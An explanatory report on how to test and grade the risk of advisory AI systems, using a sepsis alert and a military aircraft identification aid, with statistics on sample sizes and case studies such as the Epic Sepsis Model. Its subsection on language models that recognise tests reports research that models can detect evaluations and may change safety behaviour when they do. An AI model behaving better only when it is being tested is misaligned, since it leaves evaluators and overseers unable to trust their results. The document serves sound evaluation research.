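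People can also catch some errors much more easily than others. At a sensitivity of 80%, the sepsis alert would miss 200 cases a year. A nurse who examines every flagged patient can identify many of the false alarms, but gets no alert for the 200 missed patients. Their sepsis will be caught only if someone suspects it unprompted, because the hospital scores patients by hand only when the alert is off. The nurse's role may justify a lower grade for false alarms, but it is a poor reason to lower the grade for missed cases.

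It seems safer to grade the risk of an advisory system as if it acted by itself, then lower the grade once a test has shown how many wrong outputs its users catch in the time they would have in real use. Evaluators should test false alarms and missed cases separately.

### ISO 14971 and IEC 61508

Medical device developers usually manage risk under the international standard ISO 14971. They identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them and assess the remaining risk, then keep collecting information once the device is in use. If they cannot estimate the probability of a harm, they must work from its possible consequences. The standard ranks safer design first, protective measures such as automatic cut-offs second, and warnings and training last. Each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk because the standard sets no universal limit. A hospital therefore needs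 to see those criteria as well as the developer's conclusion that the alert meets them.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets. It has four safety integrity levels, based on how much a safety function has to reduce the risk. For a function in continuous use, level 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years of non-stop operation. Engineers can calculate the rate of random hardware failures from component data. For software, the level determines which development and testing methods they should use, much like the software criticality index in MIL-STD-882E.

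Such a target is useful only if "dangerous failure" includes wrong outputs. The identification aid could run for years without crashing and still mislabel an aircraft every week.

### Criticisms of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) is the best-known critique of risk matrices, the tables that combine severity and probability. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same grade, or grade the smaller of two risks higher. If severe harms tend to be rare and mild ones common, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

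The example probabilities in MIL-STD-882E make such a reversal easy to produce. A hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing one person is Catastrophic and Occasional, so its risk is High. A hazard with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing 200 people in an airliner is Catastrophic and Remote, so its risk is only Serious. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 for the first hazard and 0.1 for the second, so the hazard with the lower grade has 100 times as many expected deaths.

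The "Remote" band, which runs from just under 1 in 1,000 down to 1 in a million, is also too wide to show how well people catch errors. With the aid that wrongly labels one civilian aircraft in 1,000 "hostile", an officer who catches half of these errors reduces the chance of firing on a civilian aircraft to 1 in 2,000, while one who catches 99.9% reduces it to 1 in a million. Both probabilities fall within the "Remote" band, so they get the same grade in the matrix.

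The probabilities are often guesses, and they depend on the unit used. If 2,000 civilian aircraft pass the battery each year, a 1 in 2,000 chance per aircraft means the battery will fire on an average of one a year. The hazard is Remote if the developer counts per aircraft and Frequent if it counts per year. A developer who has to pay for the extra testing has a reason to count per aircraft.

Matrices are quick, need little data, and give engineers, doctors and commanders a common basis for discussion. A detailed numerical model would often need the same missing probabilities, and its decimal places could make guesses look like measurements. MIL-STD-882E recommends representative data where they exist and requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can challenge the unit. It grades every catastrophic hazard at least Medium unless the programme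 eliminates it. The two software tables use no guessed probabilities.

These are good reasons to use a matrix to set a minimum level of testing, but much weaker reasons to use one to rank catastrophic hazards. For those hazards, evaluators should compare estimated deaths and rates directly, with their uncertainties.

Even when the grade leaves out probability, a developer still has an incentive to grade low and can argue for a lower category, like the supplier who calls the identification aid "influential". It would help if someone who does not pay for the tests assigned the grade and recorded why the next stricter category did not apply. For the aid, that record would have to list the officer's independent sources of information, and a reviewer would see that there is only one.

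## How many test cases are enough

MIL-STD-882E doesn't define "in-depth" testing, so evaluators have to calculate the number of test cases from the claim they want to support. Testing the sepsis alert on a few hundred patients can show roughly what share of cases it catches, but even 3,000 radar tracks may not be enough to show that the identification aid's worst error is rare enough.

### Why most alarms can be false

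Suppose the sepsis alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, slightly worse than the false-alarm target discussed earlier. Each year it catches 800 sepsis cases, but it also flags 10% of the 19,000 patients without sepsis, producing 1,900 false alarms. Of the 2,700 total alarms, 800 are correct, or about 30%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

The positive predictive value depends on prevalence (the share of patients who have the condition) as well as on the alert. A hospital with healthier patients could buy the same software and find that more than nine in ten alarms are false:

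| 20,000 admissions | 5% develop sepsis | 1% develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 800 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,900 | 1,980 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 7.5% |

If the developer tests the alert on equal numbers of patients with and without sepsis, 89% of the alarms will be correct. That figure doesn't apply to a ward where one patient in 20 develops sepsis, so the hospital should recalculate it using the alert's sensitivity and specificity and the hospital's prevalence of sepsis. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity will be the same in the hospital as in the test, which may not be true if the hospital's patients have milder or earlier sepsis.

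Prevalence matters even more for the identification aid. Suppose 2,000 civilian aircraft and two hostile ones pass the battery in a year, and the aid labels one civilian aircraft in 1,000 "hostile". It will produce about two false "hostile" labels and at most two correct ones, so about half or more of its "hostile" labels will be wrong. In a year with no hostile aircraft, every "hostile" label will be wrong.

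### How precise a result is

If the alert detects 80 of 100 sepsis cases, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but another 100 cases would probably have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for the true sensitivity that accounts for this chance variation. For 80 out of 100, the interval runs from about 71% to 87% using the Wilson method, a standard formula. If evaluators repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

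Results for subgroups are much less precise. If 20 of the 100 patients were on the cancer ward and the alert detected 16 of them, the measured sensitivity there is also 80%, but the interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The alert could be missing two in five cancer patients with sepsis. Evaluators who care about the cancer ward therefore have to collect extra cases from it and weight the results so that those patients do not count too heavily in the overall figure.

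If a system detects 320 of 400 sepsis cases, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 84%. Halving the width of that interval takes about four times as many cases. Only patients with sepsis count towards sensitivity, so finding 400 cases takes about 8,000 admissions at a prevalence of 5% and 40,000 at 1%.

A small test can also reject a good system. Suppose the hospital will accept the alert only if the whole interval lies above 75%. With 100 cases, the alert has to detect at least 84. An alert with a true sensitivity of 80% would pass only about one time in five. With 560 cases, it has to detect at least 441, and the same alert would pass about four times in five. The hospital sees 560 cases in about seven months, so it needs to know how many cases the test requires before it signs a contract for a six-week trial.

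### When the test finds no errors

For the identification aid, the most dangerous error may not appear in the test at all. Suppose the army wants to show that the aid labels fewer than 1 in 1,000 friendly aircraft "hostile". If the true error rate is p and the tracks are independent, the chance of getting through n tracks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators look for the number of tracks at which an unacceptable aid would have only a 5% chance of doing so:

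(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If p is 1 in 1,000, the test needs about 3,000 tracks without an error. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,750 tracks, and if two occur, about 6,300.

If a system makes no errors in n test cases, the same formula gives 3/n as its highest plausible error rate, a result known as the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can conclude only that its true rate is probably no more than 3%.

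"Probably" here refers to 95% confidence. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, this means that if the error rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no errors would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the aid has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what else is known about the aid.

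The bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the overestimate grows when people combine probabilities. Suppose the aid has ten data links, and each passes 3,000 trials without a fault. Each link's bound is 1 in 1,000, so adding the ten gives a total failure rate of up to 1 in 100. But if the total were that high, it would be almost impossible for all ten links to pass without a fault, and the correct 95% bound on the total is still 1 in 1,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that a cautious bound can lead to a bad decision later, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". For instance, a hospital could reject a new device with a bound of 1% in favour of an old one with a measured failure rate of 0.5%, when the new device's bound is higher only because it has had fewer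 tests.

### Test cases that resemble one another

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, but radar tracks rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 tracks come from 30 test flights, with 100 tracks each. Tracks from one flight share the weather, the crew and the position of the radar, so if the aid gets one wrong, it is more likely to get the others wrong too.

A standard approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of tracks per flight and r is the correlation between errors on the same flight. With 100 tracks per flight and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so the 3,000 tracks are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding flights usually lowers the bound far more than adding tracks per flight. If the army had flown 300 flights with ten tracks each, the 3,000 tracks would be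 equivalent to about 1,580 independent ones, and the bound would be about 0.19%.

Evaluators cannot estimate the correlation from an error-free test, because there are no errors to compare. They have to take it from earlier tests or try several values. The hospital has a similar problem if the alert recalculates its score every hour, because 50 scores from one patient are not 50 independent test cases.

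Assuming that a system's decisions are independent can make a test result look much stronger than it is, because a very long run of correct decisions may only show that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how much confidence such a run justifies when the assessor doubts independence. In their example, confidence rose at first as the run got longer, then eventually fell towards zero.

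### Targets that testing cannot reach

A limit of 1 in 1,000 may be too lax for the battery, since it allows two false "hostile" labels a year. If the army would tolerate only one every 50 years, the limit has to be 1 in 100,000. Showing that the system meets this limit takes 300,000 independent tracks without an error, which is 150 years of the battery's civilian traffic.

The best-known example of this problem is driverless cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, which is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.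 If there were one death, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

It takes even more driving to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years. They concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. But the mileage needed depends on the type of harm being measured. If the fleet injured nobody, it could show in about two months that its rate of reported injuries is no worse than that of human drivers. Companies that already carry passengers can collect far more miles than a test fleet, and the section on road-transport rules covers what their records show.

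Two papers from 1993 had reached similar conclusions about software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

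Fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear early and the rest take longer and longer to find. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command-and-control system whose average time between failures rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new bug.

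Running several programs and taking a vote doesn't help much either, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, and failed independently, two would fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, each given a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Because the officer and the identification aid share some of their information, multiplying their separate error rates would likewise make the battery look safer than it is.

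Littlewood and Strigini also calculated the chance that a system will keep working after a run without failures. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will last another t hours is 1,000 / (1,000 + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours. To give it an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing or have other very strong reasons to trust it.

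### Other evidence and what it assumes

By these arguments, testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates, but many systems don't need such rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a figure on software reliability in some useful cases, though probably not in all. Testing time also depends on how often the system takes an input. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, software that takes ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their target, while software that takes one input a day would need 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. The identification aid sees five or six aircraft a day, so the army is more likely to run out of realistic tracks than computing time, and replaying the same tracks adds no evidence.

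Designers can also reduce how reliable the software needs to be by adding separate safeguards. Under British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so anyone who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. For the battery, one such safeguard could be a rule that the crew never fires on an aircraft in a civil air corridor based only on the aid's label.

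**Simulation** can supply millions of cases, including ones too dangerous to stage with real aircraft. Developers often simulate hard cases at a higher rate than they occur, then adjust the results to match the real rate, a technique called importance sampling. Suppose tracks cross in 1 of every 500 encounters, and the aid makes 20 errors in 1,000 simulated crossings. Crossings then cause an error in about 1 in 25,000 encounters. If tracks actually cross in 1 of every 50 encounters, the figure is 1 in 2,500. The estimate will also be wrong if simulated radar returns confuse the aid more or less often than real ones do, and it covers only the problems someone thought to simulate.

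**Prior evidence** includes checks of the design and the record of similar systems. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor uses this evidence to choose a prior, which gives a probability for each possible error rate, and then updates the prior with the test results. When a test has found few or no errors, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few people can justify a complete one. Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited belief, such as "we are 80% sure that the error rate is at most 1 in 10,000". The method then uses whichever prior fits that belief and gives the least favourable result.

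For a test without errors, their formula reduces to:

confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here θ is the prior confidence that the error rate is at most ε, p is the limit the army wants to show, and n is the number of error-free tracks. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, reaching 95% takes:

| Prior confidence (θ) | Error-free tracks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 |
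| 80% | about 1,730 |
| 90% | about 830 |

Strong prior evidence can therefore reduce the required 3,000 tracks by nearly three quarters, while a 50% prior does not reduce them at all. A single error greatly increases the number required under this method. If 1 in a million is the lowest error rate considered achievable, an assessor with a 90% prior would need about 7,660 tracks after one error, more than the 4,750 that the ordinary calculation requires.

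The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To claim 90%, a supplier would need eight successes out of eight on sufficiently similar systems. Few suppliers of machine learning for air defence are likely to have that record. Zhao and colleagues suggest seeking prior confidence from simpler safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods.

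The method also requires knowing whether each error was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad found that pooling the two makes no difference as long as there are no errors, but after a single error it can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. In one of their cases, the pooled analysis required only about a thousandth as many further error-free decisions as the full analysis. In another, the full analysis showed that no number of further error-free decisions would restore 95% confidence. If the log doesn't record the type of each error, they propose doing the calculation for every possible split between misses and false alarms and using the worst result.

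**Staged release** starts with a few users and expands as the record grows. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 1,000 failure-free hours has a 91% chance of running another 100 without failure, but only a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Expanding in small steps lets the deployer stop after the first failure, while few people are exposed, but it doesn't improve the 10% chance of reaching 10,000 hours without one. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, raise the possibility that accepting small risks early could bring larger safety gains later, because the cars learn from experience.

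This only works if someone notices the failures. A car crash is obvious, but a missed sepsis case may look like an ordinary death. Early users also have to resemble later ones, and any substantial update to the system makes earlier results weaker evidence. A silent trial, which runs the system on live cases while hiding its outputs, can collect many cases before the outputs affect anyone. For the sepsis alert, a silent trial followed by use on one or two wards seems enough to measure sensitivity and false alarms. For the identification aid, even a combination of these methods probably can't prove a rate of 1 in 100,000 before deployment, so the army should not rely on the aid alone to achieve that rate.

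### Setting the pass mark before the test

Evaluators need to write down what counts as a pass before they see any results, because a supplier with several attempts can pass by luck. An alert with a true sensitivity of 75% has about a 15% chance of detecting at least 80 of 100 cases. If the supplier retrains it five times without improving it, and tests each new version on 100 new cases, the chance that at least one version detects at least 80 is about 55%.

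The pass mark should also state the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components. At that level, the identification aid would need about 700 error-free tracks instead of 3,000. The plan should also define what counts as an error (for instance, whether a "hostile" label counts if the aid corrects it after two seconds), set minimum figures for important subgroups, and state how many independent flights or patients the test needs.

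The test plan also has to specify what happens after an error. Suppose the army plans to test 3,000 tracks but extends the test to 4,750 if it sees one error, and passes the aid if there are no more. An aid with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then have about a 7.6% chance of passing, not 5%. Planning for 4,750 tracks and allowing one error from the start would be better. An aid that errs only once in 10,000 tracks would pass that test about 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter test that allows no errors.

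The alarm threshold determines the balance between misses and false alarms. Suppose that lowering the threshold of the hospital's sepsis alert would raise sensitivity from 80% to 88% and cut specificity from 90% to 82%. The alert would catch 80 more cases a year and raise 1,520 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. If each false alarm takes ten minutes of nursing time, that is about three hours per extra case, which seems worthwhile for a disease this deadly.

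But more false alarms may make nurses less responsive. If they act on 95% of warnings at the old threshold, 760 patients benefit. If they act on only 85% at the new one, 748 benefit, and the hospital has spent 250 extra hours for a slightly worse result. It should therefore choose the threshold using data on how nurses respond as well as the model's scores.

For the identification aid, the right balance between false "hostile" labels and missed attackers depends on how many civilian and hostile aircraft it will encounter. Suppose a cautious setting reduces false labels from 1 in 1,000 civilian aircraft to 1 in 10,000, but raises the share of hostile aircraft the aid misses from 10% to 40%. With 2,000 civilian and two hostile aircraft a year, the cautious setting avoids 1.8 false labels and misses 0.6 more attackers. It is the better choice unless missing an attacker does more than three times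 as much harm as a false label. In a war with 200 civilian and 20 hostile aircraft, it avoids only 0.18 false labels and misses six more attackers, so it is better only if a false label does over 33 times as much harm as a miss. The commander should approve a setting for each situation in advance, because nobody can do this calculation in 40 seconds.

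## Test stages, from stored data to supervised live use

Once the pass mark is set, evaluators can start with tests that endanger nobody and let the system influence real decisions only after it has passed them. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) proposed such phases for medical AI, partly by analogy with drug trials. The table applies six stages to the sepsis alert.

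| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Whether the model's patterns hold for similar patients | Whether they hold at another hospital | The model misses the pass mark on the developer's own patients |
| The hospital's stored data | Sensitivity and false alarms for these patients | Whether the live data arrive complete and on time | No threshold gives both enough sensitivity and a workload nurses can manage |
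| Simulation and stress tests | Behaviour in rare or dangerous conditions | How often those conditions occur, or faults nobody imagined | A foreseeable fault produces wrong scores without any warning on screen |
| Silent trial | Accuracy, delays and breakdowns on live cases | How staff respond | Accuracy drops well below the stored-data result and nobody can explain why |
| Supervised live use | How staff use the alert, and new ways it causes harm | Whether the alert caused any change in deaths | A serious harm that existing safeguards would not prevent next time |
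| Randomised trial | The effect on patients compared with current practice | The effect of a later version or at a very different hospital | Patients do worse by more than a margin set in advance |

The army could follow the same order with the identification aid, ending with an exercise in which real crews use it on real aircraft.

### Held-out data and leakage

Held-out data are records that the developer sets aside before training the model. A good score on them suggests that the model has learned something that applies to new patients, unless information about the test cases leaked into training. Such a leak can happen if a patient has two hospital stays and the developer trains the model on one and tests it on the other. With a language model, the developer may have trained it on websites that contain the test questions.

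Suppose 30% of a chatbot's test questions leaked into its training data, and it answers 95% of those correctly but only 70% of the rest. It scores 77.5%, but nurses asking new questions will get a correct answer only 70% of the time. Nobody can correct the score without knowing which questions leaked. Evaluators should give such a result little weight and test again on unpublished cases recorded after training ended.

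### The Epic Sepsis Model

Good results at the developer's hospitals may not carry over to the deployer's, as the Epic Sepsis Model showed. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so it caught 33% of the sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and was right in 12% of the stays it flagged (its positive predictive value). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics.

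These results differed from Epic's partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise, though they did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. A hospital therefore has to define a case of sepsis before it can compare its results with a supplier's.

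The timing of the data matters as much. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults. Researchers calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 87% using scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% using scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered. A hospital can check for this in its stored records by excluding everything entered after the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis and calculating the AUC again.

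Other hospitals had similar trouble with late warnings. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered about 146,000 visits to two county emergency departments. Within a six-hour window, the model's sensitivity was 14.7%, and its median warning time was zero minutes.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Epic released a very different second version in 2022. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first one in August 2025, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The new version did better than the old one at all four, though results varied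 widely:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. The model gives no reliable score for these patients. Including them, it caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the 69.9% of cases outside this group). An early warning could have helped few of these patients, but a hospital needs to know that it must find them by other means.

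The study also counted sepsis only where doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. It therefore counted patients with untreated sepsis as not having it, so the true sensitivity may be lower. The invented hospital could find such cases by asking doctors to review the records of a random sample of patients the alert did not flag.

### Stress tests, degraded sensors and deception

Stored data contain few examples of unusual conditions, so evaluators have to create them. A US Air Force test shows how badly a system can fail when the data it receives differ from the data used to build it (distribution shift). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reports a general's account of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well on data from a sensor used to look for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from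 another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence in its answers was still 90%.

The general did not say how many images the test used, so the 25% is only a rough figure. The test also changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so it is hard to tell which caused the failure. Evaluators of the identification aid should change one condition at a time, then try combinations. The result is also a reason not to use a system's stated confidence as a safeguard until someone has tested it under unfamiliar conditions, because an officer who sees "hostile, 90%" cannot tell if the aid is actually wrong three times in four.

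Newer systems can also invent information, as The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports of more recent tests. For such systems, evaluators have to check that the things an output describes exist and are labeled correctly.

Sensors and signals can also fail during use. In the 2003 Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, because the system had misidentified the jet as an incoming missile. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the British inquiry blamed several factors, including the way the Patriot classified targets, the firing rules and the lack of an identification signal from the Tornado. The army should therefore test the aid by switching off, delaying and adding noise to each input in turn. The aid passes if it changes the label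 to "unknown", but evaluators should also record how often it does so, since an aid that labels everything "unknown" is useless. For medical images, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* calls for tests with severe distortion from metal implants and with anatomy absent from the training data.

Deliberate deception is harder to test for because an enemy chooses the cases. The sample sizes in the previous section are valid only if the test tracks resemble the tracks the battery will meet. If a hostile pilot finds that broadcasting an airliner's transponder code makes the aid say "civilian", every later attacker can do the same, and 3,000 error-free tracks from ordinary traffic don't show that the aid can resist that trick. The army could give a team of specialists full knowledge of the aid and a month to fool it, then record the resources each successful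 method required. If a method is repeatable and needs few resources, work should stop until the crew has a check that the method does not defeat. If the team finds no successful method, the army has learned only that those specialists could not fool the aid in a month.

### Language models that recognise tests

Artificial tests have another weakness when used on general-purpose language models, because some of these models can detect that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models classified 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model carried out tasks by itself. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that their internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones.

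*EvalDetectBench* measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. But it also cites experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to recognising tests, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. The problem may grow, because *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at recognising tests, though it covered only a few model families. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that smaller models are affected too, reacting to the format of a test, while larger ones draw more on its context.

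For the hospital's chatbot, this weakens a good result more than a bad one, because the chatbot may behave well only in response to the test, while any dangerous advice it gives shows that it can give such advice. Evaluators could present the same cases once as exam questions and once as hurried messages from a nurse, and rely on the worse result. The Epic model and similar scoring programs don't raise this concern, because they only turn measurements into a number.

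### Silent trials

A silent trial removes most of the clues that a test is artificial, because the system gets live cases in their normal form. It can also expose faults that tests on stored data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether swelling in an infant's kidney comes from a blockage. Its AUC fell from 0.90 on stored data to 0.50 on live cases, no better than guessing. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected these problems, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent trials. Testing the corrected model on new patients was essential because a fix tuned to the first group might have worked only for them.

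Evaluators also have to decide what to count. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed scores that the second version of Epic's sepsis model produced while running silently at three hospitals near Boston. Counting each hospital stay once, they found an AUC of 0.86 and six false alarms for every correct one. When they judged the model hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alarms for every correct one.

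The usual method counts each stay once and overstates the model's accuracy. For patients with sepsis, it uses only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues used the model without adjusting it to local patients, which may partly explain why the four health systems in the larger study had better results (0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over 12 hours).

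Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals mute repeat alarms, because silencing alarms for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence the alert just as the patient was developing sepsis. The hospital should therefore run its silent trial with the muting rule it intends to use and count the cases the rule hides.

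In a peacetime silent trial of the identification aid, the battery could measure how often the aid labels civilian aircraft "hostile", but it would learn little about missed attackers because almost no hostile aircraft would appear. In either setting, a silent trial cannot show how people would respond to the outputs. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that it cannot directly establish savings in workload.

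*Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that methods for silent trials vary and that no formal guidance exists. An international project is writing guidance, and its leader wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. Making them mandatory seems right for systems like the sepsis alert, because the burden of a silent trial is small compared with the harm it could prevent.

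### Supervised live use and reporting standards

In supervised live use, staff see the outputs for the first time, usually on one or two wards. The hospital in the example should keep scoring patients by hand to find any the alert misses. A doctor from outside the project could review the alarms and missed cases each week and have the authority to switch the alert off.

DECIDE-AI is the reporting standard for this early stage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* says that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups helped develop it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, which calls for a description of the intended patients and users, current practice and how the system will fit into care. The checklist also suggests that the summary include the numbers of patients and users, the main safety measures and the human factors studied.

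SPIRIT-AI sets reporting standards for the plans of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI does so for their published results. As *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains, CONSORT-AI requires authors to report how people interacted with the system, what skills they needed and what went wrong in error cases. A study can follow these standards and still be badly designed, but if a supplier's trial report has no analysis of errors, the hospital should ask for one before relying on the result.

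Without a comparison group, supervised live use also can't show that the alert saves lives. Suppose deaths among patients with sepsis fall from 15% to 13% after the alert goes live. The alert may have helped, or doctors may have started using a better antibiotic. Or the alert may have prompted more tests, which added milder cases to the patients counted and so lowered the death rate without saving anyone.

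### Randomised trials and operational tests

A randomised trial deals with this problem by randomly assigning people to the system or to current practice. The Swedish MASAI trial of AI in breast screening is one of the strongest examples. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a score that determined whether one or two of them read it.

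The organisers checked safety before the trial ended, and a markedly lower cancer detection rate with AI would have been a reason to stop. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, reported the full results on detection. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it, and did 44.2% fewer readings with almost the same rate of false positives. But finding more cancers at screening does not prove that the programme misses fewer dangerous ones, since some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm.

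The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Before the trial, the organisers had decided to accept AI only if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than without it. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI narrowly passed. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

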